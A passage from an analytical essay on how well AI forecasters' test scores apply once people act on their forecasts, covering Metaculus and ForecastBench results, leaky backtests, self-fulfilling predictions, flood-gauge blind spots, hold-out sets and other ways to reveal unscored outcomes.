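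The agency could protect the original forecast by keeping such questions out of training and relying on what the model has read. Dai's claim that the oracle won't predict the disaster would then be wrong, although it holds for a system that learns only from its scores. His worry about false security would remain, because most of the floods that would show whether the forecast should be 0.2%, 2% or 10% would also leave it unscored.

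## How far test scores apply once people act on the forecasts

AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans on questions such as who will win an election or what oil will cost in a few months. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which nobody acted on the forecasts, so it shows how well a system predicts events it doesn't influence. It is harder to say whether the same system would do well when depositors or officials read its answers.

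### How the best systems compare with people

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth and humans came third and fourth. The questions included what Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. The entrants who stayed closest to the right answers for longest earned the most points.

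Luck matters a great deal in a contest of about fifty questions. Of the top ten in the spring cup, only two humans and two AIs were in the top ten midway through the summer. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at only 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, according to the leaderboard reproduced in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, described such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

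Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval. A team of its ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
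| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the Pros' lead in the latest season is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). On the leaderboard ranking everyone individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

The other prominent result comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries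 from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests didn't detect a difference in accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

The superforecasters had last answered questions in July 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast* (2026), that they had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The firm usually has them discuss questions and revise their answers. The institute listed the old human data among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

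### Questions that no forecast would change

Good Judgment also complained about the questions. Those the institute had cited included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The firm objected that anyone with a sports or climate database could settle these two. Both also have flat response functions, since announcing a forecast would not change the number of goals or the temperature.

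Other test questions concern events that a forecast could change. Health officials who trusted a high forecast for the hantavirus outbreak might have traced more contacts and contained it. But officials were unlikely to act on a bot's tournament entry, so the response function was probably almost flat during the test, though it might not be for a forecaster they relied on.

Even if a few forecasts in a test did affect events, poor performance on them would barely change the average score. Suppose a system has a Brier loss of 0.10 on 95 ordinary questions and 0.30 on five where people react to its answer. Its average loss is 0.11, only 0.01 worse than that of a system with a loss of 0.10 on all 100. A customer who buys forecasts mainly for bank runs or epidemics, where people may react to the forecast, needs to know the loss of 0.30 on those five questions.

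None of these contests shows a system's forecast to people who can change the outcome and then scores the forecast against what they do. At most, they test whether a system can predict how people will respond to someone else's announcement. A system that correctly predicts a bank run after a senator's letter about the bank has shown some grasp of how depositors behave, which would help it anticipate reactions to its own forecast. It would also need information about how many depositors read its forecasts and how much they trust them.

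### Borrowing the market's forecast

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, the benchmark shows each forecaster the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating that price or forecast.

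The benchmark first subtracts the market's Brier loss from the forecaster's loss on the same questions. For the superforecasters this gives 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. It then adds back the market's average loss across all questions, 0.0769, and converts the result, x, to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √x)

The superforecasters' x is 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and repeating the displayed price would have scored 70.9. Always answering 50% gives an x of 0.25 and an index of 50.

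Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own basic models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

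This weakens the argument that a good score would carry over to forecasts that people act on. A market price is already a public forecast, and traders have had time to allow for how people will react to it. A system that stays close to the price benefits from this without having to predict the reaction itself. It would not have this benefit on a question that no market covers, or on one where its own forecast gives people new information to react to.

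Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that supports the same conclusion. The newspaper compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and it wrote in its explanation of one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates.

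### Backtests that leak

Backtests can't show how people respond to a forecast, and they don't measure ordinary forecasting skill well either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched the best humans because those claims rested on backtests.

One such system had a Brier loss of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Before a final statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts did not receive, its loss was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. Another researcher informally tried the system on different questions and couldn't reproduce the result. The system may also have had access to news from after the forecast date, because search engines often get the dates of articles wrong. Telling a model to ignore later information does not replace a strict cutoff.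 One experiment found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if the outcome were unknown.

Leaks make a test especially misleading when people have reacted to a forecast. A system that had read an article published after IndyMac closed would learn both that depositors panicked and that the bank failed. It could then appear to understand bank runs when it had only read about this one.

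Results from careful backtests sometimes hold up on new questions. A system called AIA Forecaster had a loss of 0.108 in a backtest and 0.1002 on 64 live market questions, although its developers said 64 questions were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. In another case, Metaculus optimised a bot's instructions by comparing its answers with the crowd's forecasts. The new instructions beat the old ones on that comparison but did worse in a live tournament, scoring 2.76 points per question instead of 4.71. The improvement didn't carry over even though nobody had acted on the bot's answers, perhaps because the crowd's forecasts were a poor stand-in for outcomes.

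### Customers who trade on the forecast

It is becoming less safe to assume that nobody acts on AI forecasts. A co-founder of Preseen told AFP that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, The Straits Times, 2026). Toby Shevlane, co-founder of Mantic, said AI forecasting was "probably already having a small impact" on markets because some of his customers traded on it. Shevlane sells these forecasts, and his guess about the size of the effect is not based on any measurement. Mantic has also worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios for how its industry might be regulated.

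Trading on its forecasts can make a poor forecaster score well. Suppose a company's shares have a 50% chance of rising over the next week, and an AI forecaster announces 60%. If nobody trades on the forecast, its expected Brier loss is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Now suppose the forecaster has wealthy customers whose buying raises the chance to 58%. Its expected loss falls to 0.0004 + 0.2436 = 0.244, which is better than 0.25. The improvement comes entirely from the customers' trading and would disappear if they stopped. Share prices are among the data ForecastBench uses for the other half of its questions, so this could eventually affect the benchmark too.

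One system's forecasts can also influence another's. If the first system's customers push a price from 60 to 68 cents, a second system may treat the new price as independent evidence and raise its own forecast. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. As Dominus notes, systems could produce that pattern without copying, but it suggests that prices are an important common influence on their forecasts.

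A successful betting record is better evidence of skill, because a bettor on most questions can't affect the outcome. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't multiply his money by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. His record therefore shows that he found many wrong prices, but not how the events would have turned out if the people involved had read his forecasts.

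Good scores also encourage people to act on forecasts, which makes conditions less like those in which the forecaster earned the scores. An Astral Codex Ten post predicts that the public will accept a precise probability more readily from a machine than from a human expert. In the post's example, it cost only $8 to ask whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the goal of a new philanthropic project. Two AI systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A donor who sees those figures may decide not to give, which would make the project less likely to succeed.

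The same author also asked both systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI development, a goal to which his political movement was devoting its money and energy. One system put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. He was dismayed but did not give up, because he thought the question was too unusual for systems like these to forecast well. If his movement had believed the forecasts and disbanded, the chance would presumably have fallen further, and the absence of a treaty would have counted in the systems' favour.

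Customers may also ask for kinds of answers that no test has scored. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know what would make an event more or less likely. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking the AI what effect an action would have, even though nobody could reliably grade the answer afterwards. A tournament record is only indirect evidence of how accurate such answers are, and they have the same incentive problems as conditional forecasts.

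### A predictor that made no predictions

Experiments provide some evidence of how people respond when an AI predicts their behaviour. For the preprint *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) recruited 1,305 people online for four studies. Three of the studies were based on a choice between two boxes, adapted from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

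Box A always contained $1. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B and was empty otherwise. They did not know the prediction when they chose, and their choice could not change what was in Box B. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

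In the second study, 45% of participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when they thought a random generator had filled the box. Participants in the third study considered everyday situations, such as whether to attend a second job interview after the first company had guessed what they would do. They gave up the extra option in 27% of cases when an AI was predicting their behaviour, 37% when a human expert was, and 11% when nobody was. People therefore responded to the human expert's predictions too, and somewhat more strongly than to the AI's.

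In the fourth study, 201 participants made the box choice five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. The researchers attributed the predictions to an AI but had fixed them in advance without using one. For 100 participants, the prediction was always that they would take only Box B, and for the other 101, that they would take both. Over the five rounds, the predictions' overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

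The whole increase in accuracy came from the group that was always predicted to take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group still took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for the other 69.4%. Accuracy in the other group stayed roughly constant.

Naito and Shirado interpret the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but part of it also has a simpler explanation. In the group where accuracy rose, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had good reason to take both next time. The prediction changed behaviour by changing what each choice paid. A credit score works similarly when a bad score raises the borrower's interest rate, but a flood forecast doesn't change the consequences of staying at home.

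Learning from payments can't fully explain the results. In the other group, Box B always contained $3, so taking both boxes paid $4. Participants who took only Box B could also have gained a dollar by switching, yet their share hardly changed. Perhaps participants who received $3 and saw that the AI had predicted their choice correctly had no reason to think they had made a mistake.

The study shows that a fixed, uninformed rule can become more accurate simply because people adjust to it. An observer who saw accuracy rise by 8.5 percentage points might well conclude that the AI was learning. The study can't show how large this effect would be for a real forecaster, because the stakes were a few dollars and the rules tied payment directly to the prediction.

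The earlier rounds of experiments also raise a problem for counterfactual oracles. Participants changed their behaviour because they knew a prediction existed, even though they hadn't seen it. If people know an oracle has made a forecast about them, withholding the forecast may not show how they would have behaved without an oracle. Officials might then mistake the oracle's forecast for the risk in a world without forecasts.

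### A better score and more deaths

A model can also keep or improve a good score while its use does harm. For example, a high estimate of the risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with a disease. Half of the 200 patients with severe disease die, as do 10% of the 800 with milder disease, for a total of 180 deaths. A model trained on these records correctly estimates the risk of death as 50% for the severe group and 10% for the milder group.

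The hospital adopts the model, and its doctors stop treating the severe cases because those patients' prospects look poor. Without treatment, 90% of them die, and total deaths rise to 260.

Hospitals often judge such models by how well they rank patients. They can pick one patient who died and one who survived, and check whether the model gave the higher risk to the one who died, counting a tie as half. The model would have scored 72% on this test before the hospital adopted it, and it scores 83% afterwards. Withdrawing treatment has caused more deaths and separated the two groups more sharply, which raises the model's score.

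A calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model forecasts a 50% risk of death for severe cases and 90% of them die. But if developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will forecast 90% and be well calibrated again. Its expected Brier loss will be 0.090, down from 0.122 when everyone received treatment.

If the doctors had instead given the severe cases extra care that cut their death rate to 10%, deaths would have fallen to 100. The model would then have passed the ranking test only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A hospital that chose models by this test would keep the one whose use killed patients and drop the one whose use saved them.

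In an election, a small reaction to a forecast can change who wins. Suppose 51,000 of 100,000 voters support a candidate, and accurate polling lets a forecaster give her a 95% chance of winning. If 4% of her supporters read this, decide that she doesn't need their votes and stay at home, she loses by 48,960 votes to 49,000. A candidate with 60,000 supporters would still win after the same reaction. Even a forecaster that knew exactly how many people would stay at home would need a good record in close races that voters knew it was forecasting. A general record on elections would mix such races with many safe seats and with forecasts that no voter had read.

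### Doubts about political forecasting

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not free governments from surprise. One of his reasons is that governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. He concludes that social and political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts.

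His argument is strongest for enemies who try to be unpredictable. He cites Handel's paradox, which holds that a very risky attack is less risky to attempt because it seems unlikely. Suppose an attacker can land in the north or the south, learns the defender's forecast, and always chooses whichever place the forecast rates less likely. Any forecast that favours one place will be wrong. If the attacker tosses a coin when the forecast is even, a forecast of 50% for each place is right, but it doesn't help the defender decide where to send troops. A perfect forecaster could do no better, so more capable AI wouldn't help.

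But reactions can also make events easier to predict. A bank run, for example, can make the bank's failure almost certain. Brenner's conclusion holds for self-defeating forecasts and for rivals who keep adjusting to each other, but not for all social events.

Brenner's objection to learning from the past is also only partly right. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without spy-plane flights over the island. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done anything similar. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Current AI forecasters also search for recent news, but in 1962 they would have lacked photographs from those 38 days too.

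He adds that some leaders ignore good evidence, as Israel's chief of military intelligence did before Egypt attacked in 1973. This seriously limits how useful a forecast can be, but it also makes test scores more relevant, because a forecast that everybody ignores, like one in a tournament, doesn't affect the event it predicts.

Astral Codex Ten bases its case for optimism on Metaculus's measurement that the underlying models improve by about 0.9 points a month. If that continues, AI forecasters should be well ahead of the best humans by the summer of 2027. The post contrasts this with the view of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how predictable those events are and humans are already near the limit. The summer's near-tie between bots and Pros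 fits both views.

The next few seasons should show which of them is right about questions that last a few months. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thought humans still had better judgment on questions spanning years, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously. Long-range forecasts also give people more time to read them and react. A treaty campaign or a bank's reputation can change much more over several years than over the four months of a Metaculus Cup.

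## How hidden gaps mislead decision-makers, and what could reveal them

Customers judge a forecaster largely by its calibration, which nobody can calculate for questions without recorded outcomes. Suppose the flood agency's forecaster answers 100,000 questions a year about tides and rainfall, as well as the 1,000 about severe floods. The tide and rainfall forecasts are well calibrated, and so are the flood forecasts at sites whose gauges survived. Only 18 of the 101,000 outcomes are missing, and an auditor might well ignore so few, even though they are nine-tenths of the year's severe floods.

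An official who has relied on the tide forecasts all year will probably trust the flood forecasts too, although accurate tide forecasts are no evidence that the forecasts will be accurate for floods that sweep gauges away.

A summary score can hide a problem even when every outcome is on record. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models' ability to rank patients by risk held steady while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the drift, but unlike the flood agency, it had the data to find it.

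### What an understated risk costs

Suppose that fully protecting a site costs 1 and a severe flood costs 100, so protection is worth buying whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.01. The true probability is 0.02, which gives an unprotected site an expected loss of 2, so the agency should buy protection. But the forecaster learned from the surviving gauges and puts the probability at 0.002. The expected loss then appears to be only 0.2, so the agency leaves the site unprotected and bears the expected loss of 2.

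Protecting 1,000 such sites would cost 1,000, and floods at those sites cost 2,000 on average without protection. If the agency also uses gauge reports to count its losses, it will find two floods costing 200 and conclude that going without protection saved 800. Adding up the repair bills instead would reveal about 20 floods.

The understatement matters only when the true risk is above the 1% threshold and the forecast is below it. How wide that range is depends on how many disasters leave a record:

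| Share of disasters that leave a record | True risks at which the forecast wrongly advises against protection | Largest avoidable expected loss per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% to 2% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% to 9% | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% to 50% | 49 |

An official can have good reason to act on the gap without being sure it exists. Suppose she thinks the true risk is either 0.2%, as forecast, or 2%. Protection is worth buying if she gives the higher figure a probability above 44%, because her overall estimate of the risk is then above the break-even point of 1%. If a flood would cost 400 instead of 100, a probability of 3% is enough. So for the worst disasters, even a weak suspicion of a gap can justify overruling a low forecast.

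### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

A forecaster can also score badly because people acted on its warnings. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of disaster in each of ten cases. Officials act every time, and no disaster happens. The forecaster's Brier loss is 0.9² = 0.81 per case. A rival that privately forecast 10% in the same cases has a loss of 0.01 per case.

The scores here are misleading even though no outcome is missing. Suppose the correct risk without action was 90%, and acting costs 20 each time because it means an evacuation rather than a cheaper flood wall. Acting in all ten cases cost 200, while doing nothing would have cost 900 on average. Officials who believed the rival's 10% would have done nothing, because an expected loss of 10 per case would have seemed smaller than the 20 needed to act.

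If the agency switches to the rival because of its better score, it will discover its mistake the following year. Officials will stop acting, so about nine of the next ten cases will end in disaster, and the rival's expected loss will rise to 0.73. The first forecaster would have had an expected loss of 0.09 on those cases. The scores will then rank the two correctly, but only after about nine disasters have happened.

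The public can make the same mistake as the agency. Fybish and Susnjak note that when measures against an epidemic work, people may decide that the forecast was wrong and trust the next one less.

### Why officials may spend too little on precautions

The economist Alex Tabarrok describes a "prophet's paradox," in which a warning that people take seriously earns less credit once the danger has passed. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), an excerpt from his paper on pandemic preparation, he recalls a critic who called the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer exaggerated. The Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, helped prevent the predicted disaster. Tabarrok argues that voters reward politicians for dealing with emergencies, not for avoiding them. He cites the UK's Covid inquiry, which found that officials had planned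 for the effects of a disease but neglected to plan how to stop its spread.

Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how officials might respond if they foresee this reaction. He compares them to a ship's captain who takes a long route around icebergs. The passengers notice that the ship is late but can't see the collision the captain avoided. After enough complaints, the captain may take fewer precautions on later voyages.

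Levmore also doubts that the paradox explains much neglect. Politicians serve short terms, so they have reason to neglect distant disasters even if voters give full credit for preventing them. An official who takes no precautions may lose her career if disaster strikes. Some warnings even earn undeserved credit. A leader who warns of an enemy and builds up the army may provoke the enemy into arming too, which makes the warning look wise.

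The evidence from pandemics is inconclusive. Conversable Economist's *prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) quotes Tabarrok as saying that the American stockpile held about 35 million N95 masks when Covid-19 arrived, against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. Many of the masks were more than ten years old and rotting. Ordinary short-sightedness could explain the state of the stockpile as well as the paradox does. France is a more telling case because it did prepare. According to *Damned if you do, damned if you don’t* (2025), it became one of the best-prepared countries in the world and then discontinued its efforts. The paradox could explain this if voters came to see the preparations as wasted, but so could a tight budget.

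An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research argues instead that governments do too much, over-protecting people against whatever misfortune is in the news and often winning praise for it. Both claims can be true of different hazards, with too much money going to disasters that have just happened and too little to those that have left no record. A blind spot in a forecaster would make the underspending worse.

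A forecaster can't fix this simply by warning more often. Econlib's *Henderson’s Law of Warnings* (2013) argues that constant government warnings about small risks lead people to ignore the serious ones. If the flood agency issued an alarm at every site whose gauge had ever failed, residents might stop evacuating when they heard one.

### Borrowing for precautions and betting on disasters

Levmore looks for ways to correct officials' incentives through law and the market. He mainly suggests paying for precautions with borrowed money and having the people who later benefit repay the debt, as drivers repay the cost of a bridge through tolls. Today's voters would then have less reason to object to the expense.

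Borrowing changes who pays, which would help if everyone agreed on the risk. In the flood example, future residents should be happy to repay 1 for a precaution that saves them 2. But the agency's forecast puts the saving too low, at 0.2, so the agency would have no case for borrowing. Levmore also warns that interest groups would lobby for the building contracts, so the money might go to the wrong projects.

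A prediction market could supply a better estimate, because traders can know things that a forecaster's scored outcomes don't contain. An engineer who has seen floods carry gauges away could profit by betting that the 0.2% forecast is too low. Tabarrok includes prediction markets among his remedies in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025).

Her profit depends on how the organiser settles the bets. If the organiser relies on gauge reports and refunds every bet on a site with no report, she will usually get her money back after a severe flood. The market price should then settle near 0.2%, the same wrong figure. The organiser could fix this by sending inspectors to the silent sites. Inspections would not help with a disaster that destroys the market itself, and traders have little reason to bet on an event after which nobody could pay them.

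When officials use the price to make decisions, it can also fail to reflect how high the risk would be if they did nothing. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a site floods, and officials fully protect the site whenever the price is at least 1 cent. If the risk without protection is 2%, the contract is worth 2 cents while the price is below 1 cent, so traders buy. Once the price reaches 1 cent, officials protect the site and the contract becomes worthless, so traders sell. The price would hover around 1 cent whether the unprotected risk were 2% or 20%. Organisers could instead cancel the bets on protected sites, but they would then face the difficulties of decision markets described earlier.

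Markets also need traders, and Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* says a public market attracts enough of them only once a story is large. It found that markets help people monitor known risks but found no evidence that they detect new ones. It also says that questions about health and climate have fared poorly. Tabarrok's market is therefore most useful for a danger that people already suspect.

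### Logging what people did

The simplest check is to log each forecast, who saw it and what they did next. For the ten averted disasters, the log would show that officials acted every time, so the agency would know that the loss of 0.81 was no evidence against the forecaster. The agency would still not know whether the risk without action had been 90% or 30%.

When people act in some cases and not in others, analysts can try to estimate the risk both with and without action. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes using two linked models to do this for patients. One predicts a patient's risk if present treatment continues, and the other adjusts that figure for later changes in treatment. The paper also explains why a single model chosen for accuracy can mislead. In such models, blood-pressure drugs often appear to raise risk rather than lower it,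 presumably because doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk. Forcing the model to use the drugs' real effect makes its predictions less accurate.

Good logs are hard to keep. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) note in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record what doctors do in response to a risk score. Even a surgeon may not know how much a score influenced a decision to operate. A log for a public flood warning would also miss the residents who heard the warning from a neighbour.

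### Withholding some forecasts

Chislett and colleagues favour a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's scores. These patients can still have any treatment, which their doctors choose as they would have without the model. Developers retrain the model only on this group, so successful treatment prompted by the scores can't cause it to understate the risk. If they choose the group at random, they can also measure whether showing doctors the scores helps patients.

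Each way of choosing the group has a drawback:

- A random sample of patients is representative, but nobody in it has agreed to have a score withheld.
- Withholding scores from whole hospitals chosen at random gives patients in the same hospital equal care, but makes care depend on where they live.
- Volunteers have consented, but they may differ from other patients, which would make the retrained model less accurate.

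Chislett and colleagues think withholding may be unethical even with volunteers if they could come to serious harm. This rules out the method for many of the events people most need to predict. They also point out that patients suffer if developers never use hold-outs, because a model retrained on treated patients may miss people who need help.

Levmore reaches a similar view of testing by a different argument. He writes that nobody can truly validate a prediction unless people ignored it, didn't know about it, or couldn't affect the event. He would like forecasters to be tested in secret. Where that isn't possible, he suggests comparing a place that acted on a forecast with a neighbour that didn't. For example, a town that hires more police can compare its crime rate with a neighbouring town's, although criminals may move to the neighbouring town and that town may copy the policy.

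None of these methods recovers a record that the disaster has destroyed. Suppose the agency has a correct forecast of 2% and protects its sites, but withholds the forecast and the protection from 100 of them as a test. The test would raise its expected costs by 100 and produce about two floods a year. Gauges that fail nine times in ten would record only about one flood every five years, so the agency would have to fix the gauges before it could learn anything from the test.

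### Measurements the disaster can't reach

An independent record can reveal a gap without anyone withholding a warning. Tabarrok also proposes testing sewage for viruses. Infected people shed viral genetic material whether or not they see a doctor, so the tests can detect an outbreak before patients reach a clinic. They would catch an outbreak that a forecaster trained on clinic records had missed. They can't show what would have happened without a warning, because a warning that keeps people at home also changes what reaches the sewers.

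Weather forecasters recently used surviving records to test a suspected weakness in AI weather models. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues had reported that three such models with strong overall scores underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. The errors grew with the size of the new record. The models seemed unable to predict anything beyond their training data.

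Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Beyond the record* that some of this error would appear even in an ideal forecast that gives a single prediction, as the three models did. Such a prediction tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, which will be too low if a tester looks only at days that turned out to be extreme. The researchers therefore tested four newer AI systems that give a range of outcomes, and scored them on all land areas in 2022, whether or not a record was broken. This penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

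On the main dataset, the AI systems beat the leading physics-based system for heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and size of record. Their advantage on wind shrank for larger records and longer forecasts. Some systems with better scores still overestimated or underestimated the overall probability of record-breaking weather. The result removes part of the earlier worry, but only for probabilistic forecasts up to ten days ahead.

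When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older models, they found that changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the rankings. Both datasets are reconstructions that rely partly on weather models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had been directly trained on. The AI models missed 50–52% of the records at these stations, meaning that the reading was above every outcome in the forecast range, while the physics-based system missed 62–63%.

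Even an ideal forecaster would miss some of the records that were broken, so missing half of them doesn't by itself show a serious weakness. All these tests were possible because thermometers usually survive a heatwave.

### Simulated histories

When no real record survives, developers can test a forecaster on simulated data. They could simulate thousands of years of weather in which each site has a 2% yearly risk of a severe flood, delete nine in ten of the flood reports, and train the forecaster on the rest. Because they know the true risk, they would see that a forecast of 0.2% was too low. A backtest can't reveal this kind of error because it uses the same incomplete history as the training.

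The test can only reveal problems its designers thought to include. If they assume that gauges survive floods, the forecaster will pass. They also have to invent how people respond to warnings, because there is little data on this. Even a simulation built on well-understood physics can be wrong about extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based system predicted large heat records too often, the opposite of the error people had suspected in the AI models.

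### A list of what nobody could score

Developers could also publish a list of the outcomes on which nobody could have scored their system. For each kind of event, the list would give the number of forecasts, the number scored, and whether the event could destroy its own record. The flood agency's entry would show that 982 of 1,000 forecasts were scored, that 18 were missing, and that a flood could destroy its own record. As shown earlier, those counts put the flood rate between 0.2% and 2%. That range includes the 1% threshold, so an official who saw the entry would know that the forecast alone wasn't enough to decide whether to buy protection, and she could send someone to look at the 18 sites.

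Current guidance for medical AI is similar, but it starts from outcomes that someone can observe. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration stresses in its guidelines continuing checks of how medical software performs in real use. According to the paper, in practice clinicians often make these checks by hand, at irregular intervals, using average scores. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have suffered serious harm.

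*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) addresses a gap that such monitoring can create. Some hospitals' AI systems may pass their output through an automated judge, which rejects answers it classifies as unsafe. If clinicians review only the accepted answers, they won't find the good ones that the judge wrongly rejected. The paper recommends that they review samples of both accepted and rejected answers, since the judge's rules may overlook a type of harm. It also advises against relying only on a fixed set of old test cases, which can't show whether the judge still works on current patients.

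Van Velthoven and colleagues call for open archives of forecasts, shared rules for verifying them, and separate reports on calibration and on extreme events. These steps would make scored forecasts easier to interpret, but a list of unscored outcomes would still add useful information.

Such a list would have weaknesses. Developers can't include a kind of disaster that nobody has imagined. Listing the attacks a forecaster is least likely to predict would also help attackers, so developers might have to share those entries only with customers or a regulator. And an official who reads "never scored" would know to be careful but still wouldn't know what probability to use.

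### Whether people would do better

A defender of AI forecasting can accept all this and reply that the alternative is worse. Officials without a forecaster must rely on their own judgement, which also has gaps. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines one civilization that spends heavily on detecting and deflecting asteroids and another that spends nothing. The first regularly finds asteroids on course to hit it. The second has no detectors, so its people could go for centuries without seeing any sign of danger and might conclude that their neighbours were wasting money.

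The US Supreme Court publishes every decision, so researchers can compare people and AI directly and find weaknesses in their forecasts. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, says that human crowds have consistently beaten algorithms at predicting court decisions. His own model, trained on fifteen years of Supreme Court data, correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes in a recent term. But *Predicting the Court* tested four leading language models from 2025 on a later term and found that standard measures overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy came from following the justices' usual ideological alignments, and they predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court went on to decide on narrow technical grounds. Their overall accuracy therefore hid a weakness in some of the cases that people cared about most.

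Such a comparison can't be made inside a blind spot, but the flood example shows what the result would depend on. Suppose 300 of the agency's sites have a 2% flood risk and 700 have a 0.1% risk. An anxious official guesses 10% everywhere and protects every site, at a cost of 1,000. The AI forecaster, whose data omit nine in ten floods, forecasts risks of 0.2% and 0.01%, so the agency protects nothing and loses 670 on average. The flawed forecast leads to a smaller loss than the official's guess, as its defenders would expect.

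If 600 sites had the higher risk, however, following the forecaster would cost 1,240 and following the official's guess would still cost 1,000, even though the forecaster would be far more accurate by the Brier score at every site. A test showing that AI is more accurate on average than human judgement would therefore not show which leads to better decisions about disasters.

The agency doesn't have to choose between them. If the same share of floods goes unrecorded everywhere, the forecaster correctly rates some sites as about 20 times more dangerous than others. An engineer who knows that only one flood in ten leaves a record can multiply the forecast odds by ten. The agency would then protect exactly the 300 high-risk sites, and its expected cost would fall to 370.
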